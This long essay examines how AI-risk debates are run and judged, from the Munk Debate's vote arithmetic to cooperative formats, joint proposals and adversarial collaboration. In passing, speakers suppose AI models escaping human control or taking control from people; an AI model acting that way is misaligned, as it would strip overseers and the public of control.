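The voting system failed at the final vote. Griffiths asked for a show of hands and, according to von Wendt, did not seem to see a clear majority. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people seated behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found almost a tie. The video shows a result of 61% for and 39% against at the end, but it is unclear whose votes that included. The organisers later asked people to vote by email.

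The official result was 64% for and 36% against, according to a reader who checked the organisers' page and commented under von Wendt's post. The motion still had a large majority, but its opponents won because they had gained votes. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives the swing as 3 points. The reader had seen 4 points there, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, also gives 4. Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would appear as 67% to 64%, a drop of 3 points, but the actual drop of 3.8 points would round to 4.

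### The arithmetic of a swing

A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote does not show that, because a swing is the number of people who left one side minus the number who joined it, and very different amounts of switching can produce the same swing. The table shows four ways an audience of 1,000 could go from 670 votes for the motion to 640.

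| What happened | Switched to against | Switched to for | Total who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporters switched | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The same share of each side switched | 59 | 29 | 88 |
| Many people switched | 200 | 170 | 370 |
| As many as possible switched | 360 | 330 | 690 |

Anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could therefore have changed sides. If only 3% did, the debate had little effect on the audience's views. If more than a third did, it changed many minds, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

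The second case shows that the winning rule favours the side that starts behind. Let p be the share who support the motion at first, and suppose that a fraction r of each side switches. Then:

support afterwards = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r = p − r × (2p − 1)

With p at 0.67, support falls by 0.34 × r, so if about 9% of each side switched, it would fall by 3 points. LeCun and Mitchell could have won the Munk Debate this way without being any more persuasive than their opponents, because they had twice as many people to convert. Likewise, if listeners who hear clever people disagree tend to drift towards fifty-fifty, the majority loses support whatever the speakers say.

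The email vote adds more uncertainty. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, von Wendt notes. Suppose it was 500, and that they were a random sample of the audience. The usual 95% margin of error for a result of 64% is then:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.042

Support in the whole hall could have been anywhere from about 60% to 68%, which includes the original 67%. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take nearly 1,000 replies.

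The people who answer an email are also not a random sample. Opponents of the motion who sensed an upset might well have been keener to reply. If 40% of opponents and only 35% of supporters replied, the supporters' share would have fallen from 67% of the audience to 64% of the replies without anyone changing their mind (0.67 × 0.35 / (0.67 × 0.35 + 0.33 × 0.40) ≈ 0.64). The official result therefore does not show that the debate changed opinion in either direction.

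An organiser can avoid most of this by linking each person's two votes through an anonymous code. The margin of error on the swing then depends on how many people switched:

1.96 × √((s − d²) ÷ n)

Here s is the share who changed sides in either direction, d is the swing and n is the number of people who voted twice. With 500 linked votes and a 3-point swing, the margin is about 2.8 points if 10% switched, so the swing would just stand out from chance. If 30% switched, the margin is about 4.8 points, which is too wide for the swing to stand out. The organiser would still know that 150 people had changed sides, which is more interesting than who won. Backup paper ballots would also help.

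### Linked answers at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 and linked the two sets of answers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes. There was no opposing team, so the result can't show how accelerationists would have fared.

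Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who answered both times, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. A show of hands on whether the risk was at least 40% would have shown that 8-point swing, but not that 39% of these people had changed their answer.

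The more audience members already knew about the subject, the less they changed their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it, though ten people are too few to establish how experts in general respond. The size of a swing may therefore depend as much on who attends as on how well the debaters argue.

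These listeners were also unusual. Before the talk, their median answer was the 40% to 60% range, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported how well it worked. Kestin and Soares treat a rise in confidence among those who changed their estimates as a sign that they had really changed their minds, but people won over by a speaker's skill would also feel more confident.

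### Beff Jezos and Connor Leahy

Some debates have no vote and can be judged only by what the speakers got each other to say. In early 2024, Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, appeared as Beff Jezos in a long online debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. The moderator hardly intervened. Leahy spent much of the first two hours questioning Verdon about what he actually believed. Verdon also asked hard questions, but Leahy's position received less scrutiny.

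The two turned out to have similar views of how technology and competition work. Verdon was also more moderate than in his posts on X. At one point he accepted that growth and free energy (the energy available to do useful work) were not the only things he valued for their own sake, a concession from someone who had written about following "the will of the universe". An opponent who had read only the movement's founding document would have prepared for a more extreme position than he defended.

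Both men talked about "bait and switch", in which a speaker defends a modest claim and then relies on a much stronger one. For example, an accelerationist might say he only wants open competition among AI developers, then a minute later argue as if any limit on growth were a crime. In a conversation this long, a listener can easily miss the change. A moderator could write the modest claim on a screen and, each time the speaker goes beyond it, ask which version he is defending.

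During the debate, Leahy said that society must limit competition and that the state's monopoly on violence ultimately enforces those limits. Verdon objected mildly at the time, but afterwards, on X, he accused Leahy of grandstanding and calling for violence. The setting seems to have influenced how Verdon argued more than anything Leahy said, since he went back to his old manner as soon as he returned to his followers. Organisers who want concessions to last could ask both speakers to write down what they agree on before they leave.

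### Max Tegmark and Dean Ball

In November 2025, Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, on his online show, Doom Debates. He took the question from the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Tegmark opened by saying that the United States has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence.

Ball mainly objected that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. He thought that by about 2030 an AI system might solve all the outstanding problems in mathematics, write better code than any human and speed up AI research, without posing the dangers that worried Tegmark. A law could easily prohibit that system by mistake. Researchers also have to build at least large parts of a dangerous system to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, and Ball feared it would become a monopoly or a global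 cartel.

Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape human control. Regulators already handle medicines this way. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not disagree. Within 15 minutes, they had replaced the advertised question with a narrower one. The new question also left out the statement's demand for public support, because a company could satisfy the experts without any sign that the public wanted its product.

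Ball still disagreed. Engineers can certify a jet engine part by part, but he did not know what a company could certify about a system that does almost anything. He also expected industries to use the regulator to block AI that threatened their jobs and profits. He preferred liability, which lets people sue a company whose recklessness harms them. Tegmark objected that if everyone were extinct, the company would have no one to pay.

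Ball conceded that liability does not help if everyone dies and works badly for any disaster that costs more than the company is worth. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not recover their losses. He agreed that such extreme risks are a classic case for government action in advance. But he did not agree that extinction was a risk to plan for, because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. He also thought governments could deal with cyberattacks and engineered diseases without a large new regulator.

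By then both debaters accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst disasters. They disagreed about whether a regulator could test for those disasters without gaining the power to stop useful technology, which was a much better question than the one in the title.

### The questioner

Nathan Young, who has run several debates and written about them, thinks bad formats cause much of the trouble. In *Debate experiments*, he starts from the theory that debaters worry about how they look to the audience and so can't admit mistakes. He tried to fix this at The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI, by giving each speaker blocks of time to control the discussion.

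In one debate there, the sceptic Sayash Kapoor faced Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects rapid and dangerous progress. In the other, Ball faced Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants stronger liability for AI companies. Young judged both decent but not great. It took a long time to reach the real disagreement, and he recalls Ball and Weil saying they had not really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also did not much want a moderator, so Ball spent more time defending his views than Young would have liked. A half-hour call before the event might have helped, and Young is considering one for future debates, though he worries that speakers are livelier when they discuss something for the first time.

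At LessOnline, a gathering for writers and readers from the rationalist community, Young tried moving attention away from the debaters. In a series of ten-minute "courtly" debates, a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions. He thought the knights cared less about defending their own positions than speakers in an ordinary quick debate would have, which makes sense because losing the argument only meant losing a game.

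Young's favourite event was a panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Only Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessOnline, could decide what the panel discussed. When someone in the audience asked a question, Young checked whether Habryka was interested. Habryka said no, and the panel left it unanswered. When Habryka wanted to think, the room sat in silence. Young found this slightly jarring but much better than a panel whose members take turns to speak on whatever comes up.

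A later discussion of China between the physicist Steve Hsu and the economist Noah Smith went less well. It was lively at times, but nobody got Hsu to commit to specific facts. Young now believes the choice of questioner matters most. His model is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who knows enough about AI to notice when a guest has avoided a question and ask it again. For future events, Young may choose the questioner before the panel.

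The evidence for this is thin. Young ran only a handful of events, judged them by his own enjoyment and did not measure what anyone learned. The panel he liked best was not about AI, and its members were not trying to defeat each other. He also mentions the rival theory that everything depends on who the debaters are. But his conclusion fits the other debates. A well-informed questioner could have asked LeCun on stage what would follow if larger language models did reach human-level intelligence, and could have stopped Verdon at the first bait and switch.

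A strong questioner also has more power to favour one side, because whoever chooses the questions decides which weaknesses the audience sees. An organiser can reduce this risk by having each camp submit the three questions it most wants the other to answer, and requiring the questioner to ask all six.

### Performance and scrutiny

Critics say that live debate rewards confidence, wit and a friendly face. The Munk Debate gives them some support. After watching his side lose votes, von Wendt suggested, among other tactics, that a team might include someone with rather extreme views, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, to make a partner like Bengio seem moderate. That might well win votes, but it would have nothing to do with whether the motion is true. A reader who had watched the debate thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and that Tegmark relied on tricks, yet came away closer to Bengio's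 view. Preparing to win also tends to make speakers more certain of their side.

One advantage of live debate is that speakers face follow-up questions, which the writer of a manifesto never has to answer. Ball can publish a long essay in favour of liability without discussing extinction, but he could not ignore Tegmark's direct question about it. Tegmark's organisation could collect tens of thousands of signatures for a prohibition without explaining how the law would define superintelligence, but Ball made him explain. Neither man changed sides, and a vote would have recorded nothing, but listeners learned which parts of each position could withstand an objection.

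Live debate is better for testing reasoning than for checking facts. While explaining his safety standards, Tegmark said that the drug thalidomide had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is around 10,000 affected babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The true story supports Tegmark's position better than his version did. Neither Ball nor Shapira challenged the figure when he gave it, and Ball went straight on to the difference between a ban and a licence. He was probably right to spend his time on that, since a debater who corrects every number will never reach the main point.

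An assistant with a search engine or a language model could have checked the figure and passed the correct one to the moderator before Tegmark's next turn. Speakers can also correct the record in writing afterwards. When von Wendt summarised the Munk Debate, he listed Bengio as putting the existential risk from AI at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Organisers could invite such corrections from every speaker and publish them beside the recording.

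## Formats that ask opponents to build something together

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, unprompted, replaced a question about banning superintelligence with a better one about licensing it. Some organisers require opponents from the start to produce something together, such as a policy, an article or a precise list of what they still dispute.

### The Anti-Debate, round by round

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "anti-debate" whose judges would score speakers partly on how well they understood the opposing view and how willing they were to change their minds. Limberg and Barnes (2019), in *What Our Politics Needs Now*, developed the idea for election candidates and imagined Andrew Yang explaining his universal basic income plan to Elizabeth Warren. She earns points for questions that help her understand it and loses one for a question that is really an attack. She then asks whether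 she has missed anything, and Yang has to confirm that she understands. They work on her objections together, and both win if their points pass a threshold.

The confirmation step enforces something like Rapoport's first rule and is worth copying. The points system is more questionable, because candidates who score for admitting doubt will admit it whether or not they feel any, and two candidates who persuade each other of a mistaken view would still win.

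Stephanie Lepp's non-profit studio, Synthesis Media, runs a format called the Anti-Debate, which begins as an ordinary debate and later becomes cooperative. Perspectiva's *Antidebate*, which describes a separate project, gives a good reason to keep some of the contest: dialogue alone often lacks the tension that holds a large audience.

In Synthesis Media's *Anti-Debate on AI*, a live event with about 85 guests, Ball faced Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The moderator, Liv Boeree, a poker champion who hosts a podcast about competition, asked whether government should now regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. She released the recording on her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, on 1 April (Boeree, 2026).

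| Round | What the speakers do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | Present their own case | 13 |
| Rebuttals | Answer the other case | 6 |
| Free debate | Argue without set turns | 11 |
| Steelmanning | Make the other side's case | 9 |
| Red-teaming | Attack their own case | 6 |
| Synthesis | Look for a position or new solution that meets both sets of concerns | 26 |
| Closing statements | Sum up | 8 |

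The two men's other interviews show how much each would have to explain in the steelman round. Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should notice a problem before the state responds. Kokotajlo would miss this argument if he said only that rules slow innovation. Kokotajlo told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years. Ball would have to explain why someone who expects that cannot wait for the public to notice.

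Red-teaming uses knowledge that an opponent may lack, since people often know where their own case is weak. Ball had already conceded to Tegmark that lawsuits are useless after a disaster nobody survives. Kokotajlo could ask himself who would restrain a government strong enough to halt the AI companies. Speakers will probably admit weaknesses more easily after hearing an opponent present their case fairly, which is a reason to put the steelman round first.

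The synthesis round lasts almost as long as the three ordinary debate rounds combined, but the prompt makes part of it too easy. It offers a choice between regulating in advance and simply trusting executives, while Ball wants a third option, in which courts hold companies liable for harm. Two speakers given such a prompt can reject both options and seem to have made progress when they have only shown that the prompt left out other options.

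We also can't credit the format alone for anything Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on, because they had published a joint proposal eighteen months earlier. In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (2026) calls the format "still experimental" and invites viewers to comment on whom they found more compelling. Their answers can help her judge the ordinary debate, but to judge the synthesis, she could ask Ball's allies and Kokotajlo's whether they would sign it.

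### Three camps at Harvard

On 5 November 2025 Jonathan Zittrain moderated an hour-long conversation between one speaker from each camp in his triad. According to the Berkman Klein Center's event page, *AI Triad*, the organisers wanted to find where the camps "most productively disagree" and where their goals might align. Zittrain asked the audience to hum for the camp they felt closest to, and some people were unsure or leaned towards more than one. He also invited everyone to suggest better names for the camps.

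*AI Triad*, on the student-run site The Conf, is the fullest account. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, the accelerationist, compared AI to the steam engine. He speculated that an "intelligence age" could sustain economic growth of 20% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the safetyist, agreed with much of this. He worried about the speed, which could compress the upheaval of the industrial revolution into a much shorter time. He argued that even a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies precautions, noting that nobody would board a plane with those odds.

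Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who spoke as the sceptic, rejected the word "transformational", which she thought carried unexamined assumptions. She objected to the industry's chosen course, in which progress means ever larger systems that only a few giant companies can afford. She said this harms markets and democracy, and endangers national security by creating single points of failure. McGrail agreed that concentrated power is a major threat, and suggested that regulators enforce antitrust law against some of the industry's deals.

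Each agreement was therefore between two people. Crawford and McGrail largely shared a forecast, while McGrail and Kak shared a worry and perhaps a remedy. But McGrail feared that one company might use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, while Kak's complaint would apply even if AI never improved again. McGrail also disliked the race between laboratories. Breaking up a dominant company would spread power more widely but might add competitors to that race, so he and Kak could still disagree about a particular antitrust case. If Zittrain had asked them to draft a rule together, they would have had to address that disagreement.

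Zittrain asked whether it would help if people could run advanced models on their own machines. Kak replied that access to a model does not give people a fair share of the value it creates, and McGrail was unsure whether universal access would solve the problem of power. McGrail's own proposals were modest. He called for more transparency from frontier developers, outside audits and tests before release. The students report that he wanted to make California's SB 1047 a national model, though the description fits the milder SB 53 better.

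### A joint proposal on transparency

Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047 both before and after its veto in September 2024. In private conversation, they found that both were deeply uncertain how capable AI would become and worried about how little the public knew of what the companies were building. In October, they proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

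1. A company would tell the public when one of its systems first reached a major new capability. It would not have to reveal how, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
2. Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from faults.
3. They would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could black out trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
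4. The law would protect whistleblowers, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

Under transparency rules, Kokotajlo would get early warning of dangerous systems, and Ball would get regulation that no official could use to block a product. Transparency also appeals to people who disagree about the facts, because each can expect to be proved right. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* places both men in a growing coalition for transparency, along with Yoshua Bengio.

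The proposal leaves two things open. Each company's own safety plan would define a "major" capability, so a company could define it so narrowly that it rarely had anything to announce. The measures could be laws or voluntary commitments, according to the TIME article. That wording let both men sign without deciding whether government should compel the companies, which was essentially the question Boeree asked them in 2026.

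### What the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both signed

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world over decades, published *AI as Normal Technology*. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, debated Kapoor in Washington the next month. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the two already agreed that governments needed more information about AI models and more capacity to deal with disruption. They disagreed about timing and about whether people would keep the job of checking what AI does. Kapoor expected they would, but Lifland thought AI would soon do that better too.

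In July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted an article from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November.

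Much of the agreement depends on the article's definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists all eleven points, with the disagreement the authors recorded under each.

| Both teams agree that | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
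| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether laboratories can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | How long the failures will last |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | How much more important it could become |
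| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems today | Whether it might do so later, once someone has shown it to be safe (only the *AI 2027* team raises this) |
| Developers should accept transparency, audits and reporting | Nothing stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
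| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would cause an explosion in ability or run into outside limits |

The right-hand column is more useful. Most of the teams' disputes depend on whether AI can get past obstacles outside the laboratory, though someone who had read only the original essays might expect them to disagree about everything. A company could automate its research and still need years of hospital trials before its medical system worked reliably. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such limits to persist, while the *AI 2027* team expects far more capable AI to overcome them. The two teams said they were working on measurements that would show early which future was coming.

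The opponents agreed on a forecast that still turned out to be wrong. Under the fourth point, all the authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. More than two years before that date, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

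The agreement about strong AGI has not lasted either. The *AI 2027* team only barely accepted "probably not before 2029", and Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. A year later he told Patel that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. People who write a joint forecast could avoid misleading later readers by setting a review date and printing each person's probability beside the forecast.

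### One conclusion for different reasons

A joint statement can attract far more people than a joint article because it requires much less of them. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised one that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had recently published arguments that AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander had replied to them in October. Tegmark and Pinker probably signed for at least partly different reasons.

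People from opposing camps could sign the statement because it accused Anthropic of inconsistency, for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People can accept that charge whether they think the warnings are right or overblown. Some signers may want the company to stop building, and others may want it to stop warning. The signatures are evidence of distrust across the camps, but they don't show a legislator which law the signers would support. An organiser could learn much more by asking each signer for one sentence on what the company should do next.

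### Writing in rounds

Writing gives opponents time to check a fact or think about an objection before they reply. In *Better debates*, tsvibt (2023) suggests that even spoken debates should have several rounds, with breaks for research, and that assistants should check claims and keep a map of the argument on a screen. tsvibt calls the list armchair speculation and recommends practising on concrete questions, such as whether to take a particular food supplement, before debating AI policy.

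A reader replied with a stricter protocol for writing.

1. Each side independently writes a statement of up to 10,000 words, and they exchange these at the same moment.
2. Each takes a day to repair the weaknesses the other statement has exposed and to attack the other's weak points.
3. They exchange the new versions and repeat the process until neither wants to change anything.
4. They publish only the final versions, side by side.

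The participants are writing for the public, not trying to persuade each other. They still have a reason to remove false claims that the opponent can easily refute, because such claims will only hurt them. The reader compares the end point to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

Opponents who revise their arguments in response to each other may never settle on a final version. Suppose an advocate of licensing has room to develop only one danger, either that someone will steal a model or that the model will escape. Her opponent prepares an answer about theft, so she switches to escape, and when he answers that, she switches back. The organiser could stop this by fixing the number of rounds. Forbidding new claims in the last round would then prevent either side from saving a surprise for it.

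In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence had a shorter exchange about whether it is ethical to work for a company that makes AI more capable. They were assigned sides at random and spent about an hour and three-quarters looking for the strongest arguments. They wrote each round at the same time, so neither could gain an advantage by writing second, but each reply came a round late. Because the sides were random, the exchange is a test of the arguments and provides little evidence of what either of them believes.

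Debating in writing does not guarantee civility. When the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in 2026, Pinker replied in an open letter that in-person debates seemed confrontational and unsuited to finding the truth. Alexander agreed but said he had wanted something closer to a duel. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before "directly impugning your honor".

His letter still shows an advantage of writing over live debate. He quotes Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply grow from animals to humans to superintelligent machines, then compares the doubts Pinker expressed about AI progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what later models achieved. On stage, Pinker could have said he did not remember the exact words. Under the revision protocol, he would have seen this record before publication and could have narrowed his claim,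 perhaps to say that abilities improve unevenly. Alexander would then have had to answer the narrower claim, and might have cut the insults to make room.

### AI as the drafter

Carlini's role in the common-ground article was to listen to both sides and write something they could correct. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the same role to a language model. They called this AI mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal people might reason together.

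Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public policy question. The model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winning drafts. The members criticised the one they liked best, and the model revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that a model can outperform an expert mediator. The participants were members of the British public discussing general political questions. Someone who has spent ten years arguing for or against faster AI has a reputation to protect and may be much harder to persuade.

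A system that chooses the statement people are most likely to endorse may favour one that commits them to very little, and better models will not fix this by themselves. For example, every camp would probably endorse "Governments should take AI risks seriously while supporting innovation". An organiser can instead ask the model for a draft like the common-ground article, which puts the remaining disagreement beside each agreement. Each side should then correct its own half of the draft, because the model may make the two positions look closer than they are.

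### Vague agreements and willing participants

In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*. The joint article does not contradict this, because the two teams found claims that follow from both views rather than a position between them. A middle position would be something like a forecast of strong AGI in 2045, which neither team believes.

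Some of the points the authors agree on commit them to little. They think it "possible" that AI will beat experts on nearly all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. They call the spread of AI "generally good" but don't recommend forcing it into everything as fast as possible, which few people recommend anyway. Other points commit them to more. They want the law to require frontier developers to be transparent about safety measures, which an accelerationist opposed to all rules made in advance would reject, and their forecast about scientific discovery was specific enough to be proven wrong.

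A simple way to test an agreement is to invent a case and ask each side separately for a verdict. For example, a company might find that a model could design a dangerous virus, decide that its safety plan did not count this as a major capability, and tell nobody. Ball and Kokotajlo could each say whether the company had broken their first measure. If they gave different answers, they would need to rewrite the measure.

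The other objection is that people who accept such invitations are already moderate. Ball's views give this some support. According to Wiblin, Ball thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years. Ball also takes the danger of AI-designed bioweapons seriously, so he and Kokotajlo disagreed less at the outset than their labels suggest. When Patel invited Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November 2026, he planned on a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected. Erdil put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought civilisation needed a serious plan. But they still disagreed on the most urgent decision, whether to pause, because Erdil thought it was too early.

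Kokotajlo's views, however, are stronger than "moderate" suggests. Lawfare describes his 2026 plan for governments to delay superintelligence, which goes far beyond asking companies to publish documents. Kapoor and Narayanan are just as far from the centre in the other direction, since they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. These participants hold strong views but are willing to work with opponents, unlike many in their camps. Nobody at these events spoke for the accelerationists who want to follow "the will of the universe", or for the advocates of caution who would bomb a data centre to enforce a treaty.

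An agreement between willing people can still shape a law, as it did with California's SB 53. But before announcing one, the drafters should show it to a few people from each camp who refused to take part, because their objections will give some idea of the opposition it will meet.

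## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations on AI risk

The *AI 2027* team and its critics wrote down where they agreed and left the rest to be settled by future events. Opponents can also agree in advance on how to settle a dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a study together, say beforehand what each result would mean to them, and publish the outcome whichever side it favours. When no experiment could answer the question, organisers can run a forecasting tournament, in which people compete to assign the most accurate probabilities to future events. Researchers have used both methods to study whether AI will wipe out humanity. The participants came to understand each other fairly well but barely changed their minds.

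### Kahneman's method

Daniel Kahneman came to adversarial collaboration through a disagreement with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman. They had run many successful experiments on a visual effect but could not agree on the role of attention in it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalls that he would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find within minutes a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. Kahneman called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit", and he too explained away the result when she finally designed a test of his theory and he lost.

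Neither of them was cheating. People usually reason forwards, from a theory to what it predicts, so before an experiment they cannot see how their theory could produce the unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can reason backwards to a small change to the theory that would have predicted it. Someone can therefore reject a test they had earlier accepted and be sincere both times.

Kahneman had a harder time with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist who doubted one of his most famous findings. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how they tested it. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank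 teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig suspected that some had misread the word "and" in later versions of the question. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to ask students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description, with different students judging each description. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought few people would misread. He predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers, whom both men trusted, arbitrated and collected the data.

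| Experiment | Average estimate for bank tellers | Average estimate for Hertwig's wording |
|---|---|---|
| First, which they designed together | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Second, as Hertwig proposed, with no unrelated jobs to judge | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, as Kahneman proposed, with five unrelated descriptions to rank as well | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment, although a parallel story about a man called James produced no error. After that, each man's prediction held in the experiment he had proposed. They never agreed on what the results meant, but they found that the error depends on what else people have to judge at the same time, which neither had expected.

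The three believed their method was new until the psychologist Edwin Locke corrected them. According to an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal, Locke had already worked in a similar way with two antagonists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### Running an adversarial collaboration

Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a protocol with eight steps.

1. Propose joint research instead of writing a critique. If the disagreement is deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.

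2. Design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes all this down.

3. If the dispute involves unpublished data, repeat that experiment as part of the first study.

4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and allow each side to propose one more.

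5. Agree to publish together. Anyone who still disagrees at the end writes a separate discussion, whose length the arbiter controls.

6. Give the arbiter control of the data, with the right to publish alongside one side if the other walks out.

7. Set deadlines and keep to them, because delay breeds quarrels.

8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that demands for major revisions could reopen the dispute.

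Suppose an accelerationist and an advocate of caution disagree about whether a frontier model would help a novice make a pathogen. They could give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, let half use the model and half only a search engine, and compare how many succeed. The accelerationist says a difference of 20 percentage points would persuade her to accept compulsory testing, while the advocate of caution says he would drop the subject if the difference were below 5 points. If the difference is 12 points, neither has to change position. They therefore need to discuss intermediate results beforehand, and each needs the second experiment that step 4 allows.

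Kahneman came to believe that people rarely change their minds about anything that matters, even after a successful adversarial collaboration. He valued the method because researchers tend to choose experiments that favour their own theory, often without noticing, whereas an adversary pushes for the ones most likely to disprove it. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made wrong predictions. He also found that the adversaries ended on friendlier terms than they began.

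Other researchers report much the same. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About a third said that they or their adversary had changed their views, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Most considered the work better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. These figures are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

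The scholars' main advice was to choose adversaries who are open to learning. They also recommended involving junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they sometimes paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she could not favour either side.

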